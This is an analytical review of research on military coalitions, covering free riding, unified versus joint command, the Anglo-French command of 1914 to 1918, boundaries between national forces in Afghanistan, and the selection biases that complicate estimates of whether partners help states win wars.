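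| Chance that the allies fall out | Share of resources each ally spends on fighting | Chance that the enemy loses | Chance that the allies win and stay together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 44% | 44% |
| 25% | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% | 28% |
| 100% | 67% | 67% | 0% |

The first row shows severe free riding. Two allies who trust each other completely lose more often than they win against a single state no stronger than either of them, because that state spends 74% of its resources on fighting. As distrust between the allies grows, both arm more heavily and the single state becomes less likely to win.

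Distrust also changes how allies divide the fighting. The economist Mancur Olson observed that when a group shares a burden, small members tend to exploit large ones. Niou and Zeigler model a war in which one ally holds 46% of all resources, another holds 29% and the enemy holds the remaining 25%. In their model, if the allies trust each other, the stronger one devotes 37% of its resources to fighting and the weaker one only about 1%. If there is an even chance that they will fall out, the stronger one devotes 35% and the weaker one 45%, because the weaker ally has more to fear.

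Niou and Zeigler call the link between distrust and success the "alliance paradox" and accept that distrust makes alliances less stable. The last column of the table multiplies the chance that the enemy loses by the chance that the allies hold together, and this product falls steadily as distrust rises. At high levels of distrust, the enemy often loses to one of two states that are also fighting each other. In Niou and Zeigler's formula, a 25% chance of falling out also raises each equal ally's expected payoff by only about 1%, and the gain disappears at 50%, though they describe the benefit as considerable.

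The model also assumes that effort spent against the enemy can be used again against the partner. Real armies lose soldiers and equipment in battle, so a government that expects to fight its partner later may prefer to save its troops. In China during the Second World War, Chiang Kai-shek kept some of his best divisions around the Communist base at Yan'an, although the Communists were formally his allies against Japan. Whether distrust makes allies fight harder therefore depends on whether fighting the enemy builds up a state's forces or wears them down.

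Niou and Zeigler's own evidence comes mainly from civil wars. They cite Zeigler's finding that about 75% of rebel alliances formed between groups that had fought each other before or were ideologically opposed. This shows that rivals often join forces, but not that they fight better than friends. Niou and Zeigler also suggest that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania raised their defense budgets because they doubted NATO's resolve. But those countries feared that their allies would stay away, and had no reason to expect those allies to attack.

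Laboratory experiments test this more directly. In one, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) let players who had jointly beaten an opponent either share a cash prize or compete for all of it. The winners were more likely to fight each other when peaceful sharing would have divided the prize unequally, and letting them make nonbinding promises not to attack did not make peaceful sharing more likely. Allies who expected such a fight did worse against the outside opponent, the opposite of Niou and Zeigler's prediction. These players chose a new level of effort for the second contest, so their effort in the first gave them no advantage over their partner.

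An earlier experiment by the same group, Ke, Konrad and Morath's *Brothers in Arms* (2010), also challenges the standard theory of free riding. Allies free rode far less than the theory predicts, even though they had no direct contact and would not play together again. The prospect of having to fight each other over the prize later did not discourage their effort. Their solidarity tended to fade quickly, or vanish, once the common opponent was gone. The players risked only small sums, though, while a government deciding whether to send another division has far more to save by leaving the fighting to its partners.

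## The case that command structure decides the result

Free riding, conflicting aims and friendly fire weaken some coalitions much more than others. Scholars who give the third answer attribute the difference to who controls the troops. They argue that coalitions waste strength mainly because several governments direct the fighting, and that handing control to one commander recovers much of that strength. Governments are slow to hand over control because an army protects a state against invasion and sometimes protects its leaders against their own people. Voters may also blame those leaders for heavy losses even if a foreign general ordered the attack.

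### Independent, joint and unified command

No government gives a coalition full control of its forces. Britain and the United States were perhaps the closest coalition partners in history, but throughout the Second World War they kept separate armies with their own regulations and promotions. Governments also keep the choice of war aims, but they can transfer operational command, which is the authority to give each contingent its objectives. In its strongest form, this authority lets a commander break up a national contingent and place the pieces among foreign units, the step governments resist most.

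Morey sorts coalitions into three types by how much of this authority the members give up. Under independent commands, the members agree on a plan and each carries out its part under its own officers. This can work while events follow the plan, but when they don't, nobody has the authority to change it for everyone.

Under a joint command, a committee of commanders keeps directing the war after fighting starts. The committee may include every coalition member or only the largest. In the 1991 Gulf War, most Arab governments refused to put their troops under direct American control, so the American general Norman Schwarzkopf shared command with a Saudi general, each controlling part of the force.

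Under a unified command, one person can send orders directly to every contingent and expect them to be obeyed. Dwight Eisenhower had this authority over the Western Allies in Europe. Member governments still choose the officers who lead their own troops, and they may forbid certain missions.

### Why one commander should do better

A single commander can decide faster than a committee. In the Crimean War of the 1850s, the four powers fighting Russia shared command and had to negotiate before every move. Morey describes the result as frequent delay and no clear plan. Committees also tend to choose the option that nobody strongly opposes, which may not be the best one.

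A single commander can also hold the members to one plan when their governments disagree. When Churchill wanted landings in the Balkans, Eisenhower refused to let landing craft leave the invasion of France, and Morey credits Eisenhower's position as supreme commander with largely ending the argument. Morey concedes in a footnote that the American military's ownership of the landing craft helped, so the case doesn't show whether Eisenhower's authority came from the command structure or from American strength.

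In Morey's account, the biggest advantage of central command is that the coalition can fight with all its forces together, so the enemy cannot defeat the members one at a time. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modeled how much this could matter. In his model, each soldier still fighting kills enemies at a constant rate. If the soldiers on both sides are equally good, the difference between the squares of the two armies' sizes stays the same throughout the battle.

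Suppose two allies with 70 soldiers each fight a single army of 100. If they attack together, they have 140 soldiers, and 140² − 100² = 9,600. When the enemy has nobody left, the allies have √9,600, or about 98 soldiers. If they attack one after the other, the enemy beats the first ally and has √(100² − 70²), or about 71 soldiers left. It then beats the second ally and finishes with about 14.

Lanchester's equations exaggerate the effect, because real armies rarely fight to the last soldier and trenches or mountains reduce the advantage of numbers. The example also doesn't require a single commander, since two independent armies that kept to a good timetable would win just as easily. The case for unified command is strongest when the timetable fails and the armies need a new one.

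### Morey's test

Morey's test covers 188 warring sides. Each side scores 0 if it had no coalition, 1 for independent commands, 2 for a joint command and 3 for a unified one. A logit regression then estimates how much each step adds to the chance of victory. It controls for who started the war, the ratio of the two sides' capability scores, and the number of states and of democracies on the side. The predicted chances rise at every step:

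| Command structure | Coalitions listed | Predicted chance of victory |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 21% |
| Independent commands | 3 | 33% |
| Joint command | 10 | 49% |
| Unified command | 17 | 63% |

None of the single steps is statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap as large about 28% of the time for the step from no coalition to independent commands, 31% for independent to joint command, and 45% for joint to unified command. The figure is only 1% for unified command compared with no coalition, and just above the usual 5% threshold for joint command compared with no coalition. The data therefore support the claim that well-integrated coalitions win more often than sides without a coalition, but they cannot show that one commander does better than a committee.

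The evidence on independent commands is especially limited because it comes from only three coalitions, the Balkan states that fought the Ottoman Empire in 1912 and the Arab states that fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Scoring the types from 0 to 3 also assumes that every step has the same effect. When Morey dropped that assumption, the advantage of unified command remained, but the predicted chances for the other two types fell and their margins of error grew.

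Two years after this conference paper, Morey (2020) again concluded in *Centralized command and coalition victory* that coalitions whose members give up more control are more likely to win. The percentages in the table come from the conference paper, and estimates often change between a draft and the published article.

### Comparing coalitions with single states of equal strength

Morey's predicted chances hold the number of states on a side constant, but forming a coalition adds at least one state. In the regression, each extra state lowers a side's score by 0.463, while each step in command raises it by 0.675. A state that takes on one undemocratic partner under independent commands therefore gains only 0.212. A democratic partner helps more because each democracy on a side adds another 0.784. Morey concludes that a small coalition of democracies may do better than a larger one that also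 includes undemocratic states.

These weights can also be used to compare a coalition with a single state of the same total strength. A lone, undemocratic state attacked by an equally strong enemy has about a 20% chance of victory. If a coalition of undemocratic states with the same combined capability score takes its place, the weights give these chances:

| Members | Independent commands | Joint command | Unified command |
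|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 23% | 37% | 54% |
| Four | 11% | 19% | 32% |

Four such states do about as well as the single state under a joint command, much worse under independent commands, and better under a unified command. Command alone can't easily explain why they do better, since a single state also has one commander. The coalitions that unified probably had other advantages that the regression does not measure. The weights are also uncertain because most sides with more than one state were coalitions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of states from the effect of command.

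### Coalitions have to survive long enough to unify

Command structures change during a war, and Morey generally codes each coalition by the most integrated structure it reached. Morey codes the Allies on the Western Front as unified, although they had one commander for less than eight months at the end of a war that lasted more than four years. Austria and Germany on the Eastern Front are an exception. They tried a unified command for less than a month, and Morey codes them as joint.

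Counting a coalition as unified if it ever appointed a single commander can make unified command look effective even if it makes no difference. Suppose 10 of 40 coalitions collapse in the first year, before any has appointed a single commander. Half of the 30 survivors then appoint one, and two-thirds of each half win. The unified group wins 10 wars out of 15, or 67%. The rest win 10 out of 25, or 40%, because they include the 10 that collapsed. Medical researchers call this error immortal time bias, because patients who receive a drug late in a study must have survived until then.

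Some entries are also debatable. Morey's text describes the coalition that fought the Boxer Rebellion in China in 1900 as commanded by a committee of all its members, but the table lists its command as unified. The entry may refer to Alfred von Waldersee, the German field marshal whom the powers accepted as commander-in-chief. Waldersee reached China only after the coalition had taken Beijing, so even if he had real authority, it cannot explain the main victory.

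A coalition can also be unified in name while its members act alone. Morey codes Peru and Bolivia as unified in the War of the Pacific, which they lost to Chile. But the Bolivian president, Hilarión Daza, withdrew his best troops because he feared that losing them would expose him to a coup.

Morey notes that no coalition in the data lost to a coalition with a weaker command structure, but draws no strong conclusion because coalitions faced each other in only two cases. In the war of 1866, however, Austria and its German allies, which Morey codes as unified, lost to Prussia and Italy, which fought in parallel. This would contradict Morey's observation if Prussia and Italy counted as a coalition, but they do not.

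### Britain and France, 1914 to 1918

Supporters of unified command most often cite the Western Front, where Britain and France tried several command arrangements against the same enemy. The two countries had good reasons to cooperate from the start. Their troops had fought side by side in China in 1900, they had settled their colonial disputes in 1904, and their officers had held talks since 1905.

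Britain and France still quarreled within weeks of the outbreak of war. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer attribute this to slightly different aims. Both governments wanted to drive the Germans out of France and Belgium, but Britain had a small army with few reserves and an empire to guard. Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, ordered Sir John French, the army's commander in France, to keep losses low and told him he would never come under an Allied general's orders. But Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, believed he commanded every Allied soldier in the theater.

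In early September 1914 Joffre planned a counterattack along the river Marne. The British had suffered badly at Mons and in the retreat, and their commander, Sir John French, wanted to avoid exposed positions and keep a way to withdraw. Joffre appealed to London and went to British headquarters to plead for help. The argument delayed the attack, which gave the Germans more time to prepare their defenses. Once the battle began, Sir John put himself under Joffre's direction and the two armies worked together well. Afterward he resumed his independence, with Kitchener's support.

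In October, Joffre settled on a compromise in which Sir John would command all the British troops, and General Ferdinand Foch would command the French troops in the same area and coordinate with him. At the First Battle of Ypres the two armies were so mixed together that, according to the British general Henry Wilson, neither could issue an order without the other's approval. The Allies stopped the German attack despite this divided authority, which modern military doctrine warns against.

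The Allies first tried a single commander in February 1917, when the British government agreed to place its army under the French general Robert Nivelle for one offensive. The attack failed in April with heavy losses, and parts of the French army mutinied. Giving one general control of both armies had also made both depend on his plan. After a crushing Italian defeat at Caporetto that autumn, the Allies set up the Supreme War Council, a body of political and military leaders meant to plan a common strategy, but the national commanders kept control of their armies.

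In March 1918 Germany attacked in force, hoping to win before the Americans arrived in large numbers. The British and French armies each began to protect themselves rather than hold the front together, and the Germans nearly separated them. On March 26 the two governments assigned Foch to coordinate their armies, and in April they extended his authority to the strategic direction of operations. National commanders kept tactical control and could appeal to their own governments.

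The crisis also led the Americans to compromise. The British and French wanted to send each new American division wherever the need was greatest, under a foreign corps commander. The American commander, John Pershing, had orders to build a separate army. His government feared that troops scattered along the front would lose morale and get no credit for what they did. During the German offensive, he let divisions go into the line early on condition that they return to American corps as soon as the military situation allowed.

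Foch moved French divisions north to support the British in April, and from July he organized the series of attacks that ended in the armistice. According to Grieco (2023), the head of the British mission to the French army was relieved to have "a central authority to fight the battle as a whole". Grieco also cites a German judgment that Foch had put a common purpose ahead of the Allies' separate interests. Morey thinks the arrival of American forces mattered but still credits the unified command with giving the Allies their best chance of winning quickly.

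The story partly supports that view, especially for the spring, when Foch could send reserves across the boundary between two armies that had each been looking after its own front. It is weaker evidence about the final offensive. By November about two million American soldiers had reached France, and Germany had lost several hundred thousand of its own in the attacks of the spring and summer, so the Allies might have won in 1918 or 1919 even under a committee.

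### Defeat as a cause of unity

The Allies set up the council after Caporetto and appointed Foch after the March offensive, so both steps followed defeats. The political scientist Sara Moller argues in *Learning from Losing* that this is common, because members of a battlefield coalition prefer to keep their autonomy but give up some of it for better coordination when their combined losses mount. If Moller is right, the command structure is partly a result of how the war is going, so simply comparing unified and divided coalitions confuses cause and effect.

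This could bias the comparison in either direction. A coalition that unifies its command because it is losing starts from a bad position, so comparing it with others may understate what the new commander achieves. But coalitions with large reserves, or with an ocean or a long front to retreat behind, are more likely to survive a defeat and learn from it, and they would often win in the end whoever was in command.

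In 1940, the British army in France served under a French general, though its commander could appeal to London. Germany defeated the Allies in six weeks, which left Britain and France no time to learn. Morey's table has one entry for the Allies in Western Europe in the Second World War, coded as unified, and no separate entry for this defeat.

Grieco's 2016 doctoral thesis, *War by coalition*, compares the partnership of 1914 to 1918 with that of 1940 and statistically analyzes coalition wars between states from 1816 to 2007. In Grieco's theory, the most effective coalitions, in addition to having a single commander, plan jointly at both the political and military levels, staff the commander's headquarters with officers from several members, and share information freely. These arrangements reduce the members' fears about one another, which lets them coordinate more closely. Grieco concludes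 that differences in these institutions explain why some coalitions fight better than others, and why the same coalition fights better at some times than at others.

Comparing the same two countries in two wars rules out explanations based on which countries were involved. But the enemy had also changed. German tanks and aircraft in 1940 moved much faster than the armies of 1914, so a slow Allied headquarters did more harm.

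### The best structure may depend on the partners

In *Organizing for performance*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer argue that the command structure has to fit what each partner brings to the battle, whereas Morey's theory implies that more central control is always better. A good structure uses contributions of different sizes efficiently and discourages members from shirking, while the wrong one makes the coalition fight badly. The paper finds strong support for this in Anglo-French operations in the First World War and Axis operations in the Second.

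Mahoney's doctoral dissertation, *How Friends Fight* (2023), reaches a related conclusion from better data. Mahoney recorded the command arrangements of coalitions from 1900 to 2003 separately for each front and each day, so the data do not assign the command structure of the First World War's last months to its first years. Mahoney treats strategy as a bargain among governments over their objectives, the resources they commit and who decides. Command institutions make some of these bargains easier, by giving each partner credible information about the others, but make other bargains harder. Mahoney finds that they improve strategic performance when bargaining power is evenly distributed and reduce it when it is not.

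The main case for unified command comes from Britain and France in 1918, which were close to equals, and Mahoney expects unified command to help in that kind of coalition. Where one partner dominates, the others may follow its lead without much formal integration. Hungary and Romania both fought beside Germany against the Soviet Union, although they hated each other so much that the Germans had to keep their armies apart. Once, when a Romanian unit moved in behind a Hungarian formation, the Hungarian commander threatened to turn around and form a line of battle against it. Morey suggests that the two could serve in one coalition because both accepted German leadership.

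If command helps some coalitions and harms others, Morey's percentages are averages over both kinds. A government choosing a structure would need to know which kind of coalition it was in.

### Boundaries between armies in Afghanistan

Comparing whole wars makes it hard to separate the effect of command structure from the effects of everything else that differs between them. *Team Production on the Battlefield* (Fetzer, Vanden Eynde and Wright, 2024) avoids much of this problem by comparing places within one war. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan had troops from 28 countries under a single overall commander, but different countries ran the provincial reconstruction teams and the regional commands above them.

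Fetzer and colleagues first studied land within 10 kilometers of provincial borders between July 2008 and March 2010. Along some stretches the same countries were in charge on both sides, while along others responsibility changed at the border. They compared stretches within the same province, because NATO may have sent certain countries to the most violent provinces. They divided the map into small squares, and in an average quarter insurgents made direct-fire attacks in 7.0% of them. The chance of an attack was 3.2 percentage points higher where different countries met at the border. Aid projects, which reached 4.5% of squares on average, were 2.4 points less likely there.

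This could be small-scale free riding. A patrol near the border also protects the neighboring province, but its commander gets little credit for that if another army holds the province. Differences in language, equipment and rules on the use of force may matter too. The divided stretches were also about 500 meters higher on average, and insurgents may find it easier to fight in mountains. The estimates control for elevation, roads, airports and population, but other differences could remain.

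The second test used changes over time. When NATO moved responsibility for a region from one country to another, some provinces gained or lost a split between the country running the province and the one running the region. New splits were associated with roughly twice as many attacks and a drop of more than 15 percentage points in the share of residents who called security good. This evidence is weak because it comes from only eight changes. Five introduced a split, and three of those five coincided with the province getting its first reconstruction team. A new foreign base could attract attacks whichever country ran the region.

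Insurgents in Afghanistan did not fight like the armies in the wars Morey studied, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about battles between states. But the results suggest that appointing a single commander does not remove the problems that arise where two national forces meet.

### Practice in fighting together

Cappella Zielinski and Grauer found that battlefield coalitions won nearly 60% of their battles when at least two members had fought a major battle together in the previous 25 years, and 40% otherwise. The difference is statistically significant at the 1% level. Battlefield coalitions as a whole won about 54% of their battles, which implies that roughly 30% of them lacked this shared experience.

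Experienced coalitions also did better than inexperienced ones in similar situations. Among outnumbered coalitions, experienced coalitions won over 50% more of their battles. Among coalitions whose members had a defense treaty, the experienced ones won 60% more, so a treaty signed in peacetime did not replace practice. Experience made no difference to coalitions that included American forces or consisted only of democracies, which won more often than they lost either way.

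Partners who have fought together may know whose radios work and which general answers requests for help. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer think the main benefit of that experience is political, because partners learn how much authority each will accept from the others. They add that joint exercises help but cannot replace combat, and that insisting on a single commander may do harm if partners will not accept one.

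Survival could explain part of the gap here too. Battles earlier in the same war count as experience, so a coalition that loses its first battle and breaks up adds one defeat to the inexperienced group and nothing to the experienced group. A coalition strong enough to fight ten battles adds up to nine to the experienced group. Experienced coalitions would then win more often even if none of them had learned anything. A fairer test would be whether the same coalitions' results improve from one battle to the next.

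The Anglo-French case also fits the finding less well than it first appears. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer use it to show how new partners struggle over command. But British and French troops had fought together in China 14 years before Joffre and Sir John French argued about the Marne, so they already counted as experienced under the 25-year rule.

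## Whether the coalition or its strongest member wins

*Belligerents in Battle*, the dataset behind the finding about experience, covers 984 sides in 492 battles from 62 wars. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer identify 228 of these sides as battlefield coalitions. In a simple comparison, the coalitions won almost 54% of their battles, while belligerents without partners won 45%. The coalitions also suffered fewer casualties.

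Partners may have caused the difference, or states that were going to win anyway may have attracted partners. Which explanation is right matters most to a weak state looking for help. If having partners makes a state more likely to win, almost any partner should improve the weak state's odds. If strong states win and others join them, the weak state needs one strong partner, and three weak ones may do it little good.

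The gap is also less certain than the number of battles would imply. If every battle were independent, the true gap could be from about 1 to 16 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the dataset has about eight battles per war, often between the same armies. The counting rules matter too. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer treat colonial troops under imperial command as part of the empire's army, so a British force with Indian divisions counts as a single belligerent.

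### Removing the Americans and the treaty allies

American forces took part in about 34% of the coalitions. When Cappella Zielinski and Grauer leave out the battles that involved the United States, the remaining coalitions win slightly less often than belligerents fighting alone, but the difference is not statistically significant. If the coalitions without American forces won about 45% of their battles, the ones with American forces must have won about 70%.

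Coalitions with American forces were also larger. They averaged 3.2 members and supplied 58% of all the troops in their battles, outnumbering their enemies by about 1.4 to 1. Other coalitions averaged 2.3 members and roughly matched their enemies in numbers. Some of the extra troops came from partners, so part of the apparent American advantage may be due to having partners.

A similar test leaves out coalitions in which at least two members had signed a defense treaty before the war, a little under 40% of all coalitions. Without them, coalitions won 46.9% of their battles and single belligerents 45.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The treaty coalitions must therefore have won about 65% of theirs. The two tests remove some of the same battles, such as Operation Anaconda, which American troops and treaty allies fought in Afghanistan in 2002.

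Such tests are easy to overinterpret, because removing the most successful third of any group lowers its average. Removing a different third can raise it. About 40% of the coalitions included a non-state force, such as a rebel movement, and those coalitions lost most of their battles. Excluding them would raise the coalitions' share of victories from 54% to at least 55%, and probably higher.

The removal tests show that coalitions have no general advantage, since most did no better than armies fighting alone. Partners may still have helped American armies, but testing that requires comparing the same kind of army with and without partners.

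Cappella Zielinski, Grauer and Poast, in *Better Together Or Alone?*, a set of early slides, made a comparison of this kind for 130 land battles in the two world wars. They grouped the sides by regime type:

| Type of side | Won when alone | Won in a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 65% of 52 | 64% of 28 |
| Non-democracies | 30% of 154 | 50% of 18 |

Across both rows, coalitions won about 59% of the time and lone sides about 39%. But democracies made up 61% of the coalitions and only 25% of the lone sides, and they won about two-thirds of their battles whether they fought alone or in a coalition. Comparing each coalition with lone sides of the same regime type shrinks the average gap from 20 points to about 7, so most of the raw advantage came from the coalitions' mix of regimes.

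Cappella Zielinski and colleagues explain the pattern as a ceiling effect, in which democracies already fight so well alone that partners cannot improve their results much. The estimated gain for non-democracies is based on only 18 coalitions, and the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to more than 40 points. Germany, which fought beside Austrian, Italian, Hungarian and Romanian troops in these wars, may account for some of that gain, as the United States does in the larger dataset.

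### How strong states can make partners look useful

Coalitions can win more often than single states even when partners do nothing, if strong states have partners more often than weak ones. Suppose strong states and weak states each fight 100 wars, and strong states win 80% of theirs and weak states 40%, with or without partners. If strong states have partners in 60 of their wars and weak states in only 20, coalitions would win 70% of their wars and states fighting alone about 53%.

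| | Wars with partners | Victories | Wars alone | Victories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong states | 60 | 48 | 40 | 32 |
| Weak states | 20 | 8 | 80 | 32 |
| Total | 80 | 56 (70%) | 120 | 64 (53%) |

In the example, coalitions win 17 percentage points more often than single states, although no state gained anything from a partner. The gap exists because strong states fight three-quarters of the coalition wars but only one-third of the wars fought alone. Comparing strong states only with strong states, and weak with weak, removes the gap.

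With the same rates of victory, strong states would need to be only about 22 percentage points more common among coalitions than among lone sides to produce a nine-point gap like the one in the battle data.

Governments have good reasons to join the side that is likely to win. They can expect to lose less and gain more than they would on the other side, and a strong state can offer its partners money and protection. Italy stayed out of the Second World War for nine months, then joined Germany's side in June 1940, when France was close to defeat.

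Latecomers like Italy are common. Chiba and Johnson's *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration* covers 255 international crises between 1946 and 2001, 54 of which involved a coalition. In 31 of those, the coalition formed only after the crisis had begun, so its members had at least some chance to see how it was going.

Graham and colleagues estimated the effect of partners separately for a war's original participants and for joiners, the states that entered after the war began. Joiners made up about half of the war participants in their data. For an original participant with an even chance of victory, one partner raised that chance to about 54%, a significant gain. For a joiner, one partner raised it to about 52%, which was not significant, although the combined strength of joiners' partners did help them.

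Separating the two groups does not remove the problem, because an original participant's partners include states that joined later, and some may have joined because it was winning. Its number of partners would then be partly a result of its success.

### Coalitions also form against strong enemies

States also seek partners when they are in trouble, which makes coalitions look less effective than they are. A government that expects an easy victory has little reason to share the spoils or the command. Several of the largest coalitions in history formed against states that had already beaten most of their neighbors, including Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany.

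This bias can be just as large. Suppose partners add 10 percentage points to a state's chance of victory. States fight 100 wars against weak enemies, in which they win 70% of the time alone and 80% with partners, and they take partners in 20. They fight another 100 against strong enemies, in which they win 30% alone and 40% with partners, and they take partners in 60. Coalitions then win 40 of their 80 wars, or 50%, and single states win 68 of 120, or 57%, so coalitions have the worse record even though partners raised the chance of victory in every war they joined.

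Graham and colleagues found some evidence of this pattern. In their sample of wars and lesser disputes, states facing stronger opponents were more likely to have partners. A state with a 20% chance of having a partner would have about a 26% chance if its opponents held a further 10% of the world's capabilities. In wars alone, the relationship runs in the same direction but is mostly not statistically significant. On the corrected list of wars by Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, it is not significant in either direction.

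There are signs of this in the battle data too. Coalitions without a prior defense treaty fought on a member's home territory 56% of the time, compared with 41% for single belligerents, as one would expect if many of these coalitions formed to rescue a state under invasion. The world-war coalitions were more likely than other coalitions to have fought together before (85% against 70%), but they lost more of their troops in an average battle (27% against 18%). A likely reason is that their enemies were stronger.

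The joint model of partners and victory by Graham and colleagues is meant to allow for both kinds of bias. It estimates the correlation between the unexplained parts of its two equations, one for partners and one for victory. A positive correlation would mean that some unmeasured advantage both attracts partners and helps win wars. A negative correlation would mean that states with partners tend to be in worse positions than their recorded strength suggests.

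The correlation is negative in most versions of the war analysis. This supports the view that coalitions form in hard cases and that simple comparisons understate how much partners contribute. But the estimates are often too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and in a few versions they are positive.

The model's design also has a weakness, because every variable that Graham and colleagues use to predict whether a state has partners appears in their equation for victory. To separate the effect of partners from the reasons for having them, a researcher needs a variable that affects the outcome only by changing a state's chance of finding partners. Without one, the separation depends on an assumption about the statistical distribution of everything the model leaves out, which is a weak basis for choosing between two biases that point in opposite directions.

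### Whether a larger coalition is a better one

If partners cause victory, having more of them should make a side more likely to win. Graham and colleagues find that it does, but Morey finds the opposite. In Morey's regression, each additional state cuts the odds of victory by about 37%, which would lower a 50% chance of winning to about 39%. The estimate is significant at the 5% level.

The two studies make different comparisons. Graham and colleagues hold a state's own strength and its enemies' strength constant, so an extra partner adds its own army and industry. Morey holds the ratio between the two sides' total strength constant, so an extra member divides the same strength among more governments. A state can therefore be better off with a partner than alone, even though two states, each half as strong, do worse than one state at full strength.

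Morey also holds the command structure and the number of democracies constant, while Graham and colleagues control only for the state's own regime. The difference matters because, by Morey's estimates, adding a democracy to an existing coalition improves its odds by about 38%, while adding a non-democracy reduces them. Growth therefore helps on average if at least 59% of the new members are democracies. The American-led coalition in the Korean War exceeded that share, at 73%.

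The way of counting can reverse the result even when the wars are identical. Suppose ten coalitions fight ten wars against single states. Six of them have two members, three have five and one has thirty:

| Size of coalition | Coalitions | Coalitions that won | Member states | Members on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6 | 4 (67%) | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Five | 3 | 1 (33%) | 15 | 5 (33%) |
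| Thirty | 1 | 1 (100%) | 30 | 30 (100%) |
| All with more than two | 4 | 2 (50%) | 45 | 35 (78%) |

Coalitions with more than two members won less often than pairs (50% against 67%) if we count each side once, as Morey does, but more often (78% against 67%) if we count each member state separately, as Graham and colleagues do. One very large winning coalition causes this difference, and the real data contain at least one such case, the 1991 coalition.

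Counting cannot explain the whole link between partners and victory, however. In Graham and colleagues' wider sample, that link is strong and stable, and joiners make up only about 15% of participants. Large coalitions probably do help in disputes short of war.

There is a little more evidence from battles that larger coalitions fight less well. Cappella Zielinski and colleagues compared loss-exchange ratios in the world wars, meaning the number of casualties an army inflicts for each one it suffers. Coalitions of two averaged 2.62 and coalitions of three or more averaged 1.99. But judging by their figures for democratic and undemocratic coalitions, only about ten had three or more members, and about eight of those were democratic. That is too few to show whether size or some other feature of those battles lowered the ratio.

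The full set of battles cannot show whether additional members helped coalitions win. Coalitions with American forces were both larger and more successful than the rest, so the additional members may have helped, or they may have joined because the Americans had.

### What the capability score misses

Separating a coalition's effect from its strongest member's requires a good measure of strength. If the measure is poor, controlling for it leaves much of the real difference in strength unaccounted for, and that difference then looks like an effect of things correlated with strength, such as having partners or being a democracy.

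The capability score looks like a poor predictor of victory in Morey's results. The ratio between the two sides' scores falls just short of statistical significance, and its estimated effect is tiny. If a side has an even chance of winning against an equal enemy, doubling its strength raises that chance to only about 52%, and having ten times the enemy's strength raises it to about 65%. Starting the war would raise it to about 80%. War planners would not believe that striking first helps more than a tenfold advantage in strength.

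Some of the problem comes from ignoring distance and troop quality. Morey also takes the score from the last year before the war, which leaves out whatever a state mobilizes later. The score depends so heavily on population and industry that since the 1990s it has ranked China above the United States, mainly because of China's population and steel production, although American forces were far better equipped throughout the 1990s.

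Using a ratio also makes the scale lopsided. A side ten times stronger than its enemy has a ratio of 10, which is 9 above an even match, while its enemy's ratio of 0.1 is only 0.9 below. A few overwhelming coalitions therefore have very high values, and because the chance of victory cannot exceed 100%, they lower the estimated effect of each one-unit increase in the ratio. Morey tried sums and averages of the scores instead, but they fitted the outcomes less well.

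Graham and colleagues get stronger results from the same score, which they use to compare the effects of the number of partners and their combined strength. Using Stam, Reiter and Horowitz's corrected list of wars, they find that when both are in the model, the number of partners has no effect on victory, while combined strength has a large and significant one. If a state has an even chance of winning and its partners' strength rises by 5% of the world total, its chance rises to about 57%, almost exactly as much as if its own strength had risen by that amount.

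This fits the view that strong members win wars and that the number of partners they have matters little. It also conflicts with the estimates from the original list, in which the ordered model gave a partner's strength much less value than a state's own. Changing the model and making fairly modest revisions to the list altered the answer, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

### What would settle the question

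The easiest next step would be to fit Morey's 188 warring sides with the controls that Graham and colleagues use, and the state-by-state records with Morey's controls. If the sign on coalition size changed with the unit of analysis and not with the controls, the dispute would be mostly about whether to count sides or individual states.

To tell whether the strongest member wins by itself, researchers need records of what each member contributed. Cappella Zielinski and colleagues collected members' troop contributions and casualties for the world-war battles. With such records for every war, a researcher could compare how the same army performed against similar enemies with and without partners. If a coalition's results tracked its largest contingent's record when fighting alone, and extra members made no difference, the strongest-member explanation would be well supported.

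Researchers also need to know when each partner arrived and how the war was going at that point. Chiba and Johnson use part of this information by dividing each crisis into the time before and after a coalition formed, which turns 255 crises into 307 observations. This way, they do not count a long crisis that attracted a coalition late as one that the coalition prolonged. They then estimate coalition formation and crisis length together, with a method that extends instrumental variables, the kind of outside influence that the joint model of Graham and colleagues lacks.

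Chiba and Johnson found that coalitions lengthened crises by about 284 days, nearly twice the average length of a crisis in their data. They studied duration rather than victory, but the same method would work for victory with a good instrument. One might be a change of government in a potential partner for reasons unrelated to the war. Another might be an independent record of how contemporaries rated each side's chances before the partner joined, such as government bond prices.

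*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*, by Kenkel and Ramsay, simulates an earlier American entry into the world wars. The simulation is a better test of a strong member's value than deleting American battles from a list, because deletion also removes the enemies the Americans chose to fight. Better records of each member's effort would help check the behavior the model assumes.

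## Weak members and limits that governments place on their troops

If strong members account for much of a coalition's success, weak ones may account for some of its failures. The saying that a coalition is only as strong as its weakest member can mean that a weak army adds little, or that it gives the enemy an easy place to attack. It can also mean that a weak army holds back its partners, who have to protect it, wait for it or settle for plans that its government will accept.

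An ally that adds little does no harm beyond the supplies it uses, unless its line breaks, which can lose the war for its partners. Suppose a coalition and a single state have 24 divisions each. Three coalition members hold neighboring sectors of the front, two with 10 divisions each and one with 4. The single state keeps 6 divisions opposite each strong sector and masses the other 12 against the weak one. It then outnumbers the defenders there three to one, the ratio that planners traditionally want before they attack. If the coalition had spread its troops evenly, the same 12 divisions would have faced 8, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1.

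The weak member is dangerous here only because its partners did not each move two divisions into its sector. They may have seen the threat too late, or their governments may not have allowed the move.

### Past success and diverse membership

Cranmer and Menninga (2018), in *Coalition Quality and Multinational Dispute Outcomes*, tested whether a coalition's quality, which they define as skill, coordination and legitimacy, affects its chance of getting what it wants from a dispute. Coalitions did better when their members had a history of success, both alone and with the same partners. More diverse members should make a coalition look more legitimate, but diversity had only a weak effect on success. They infer that diverse partners also find it harder to cooperate. The effects of quality differed between coalitions that started a dispute and those that were defending.

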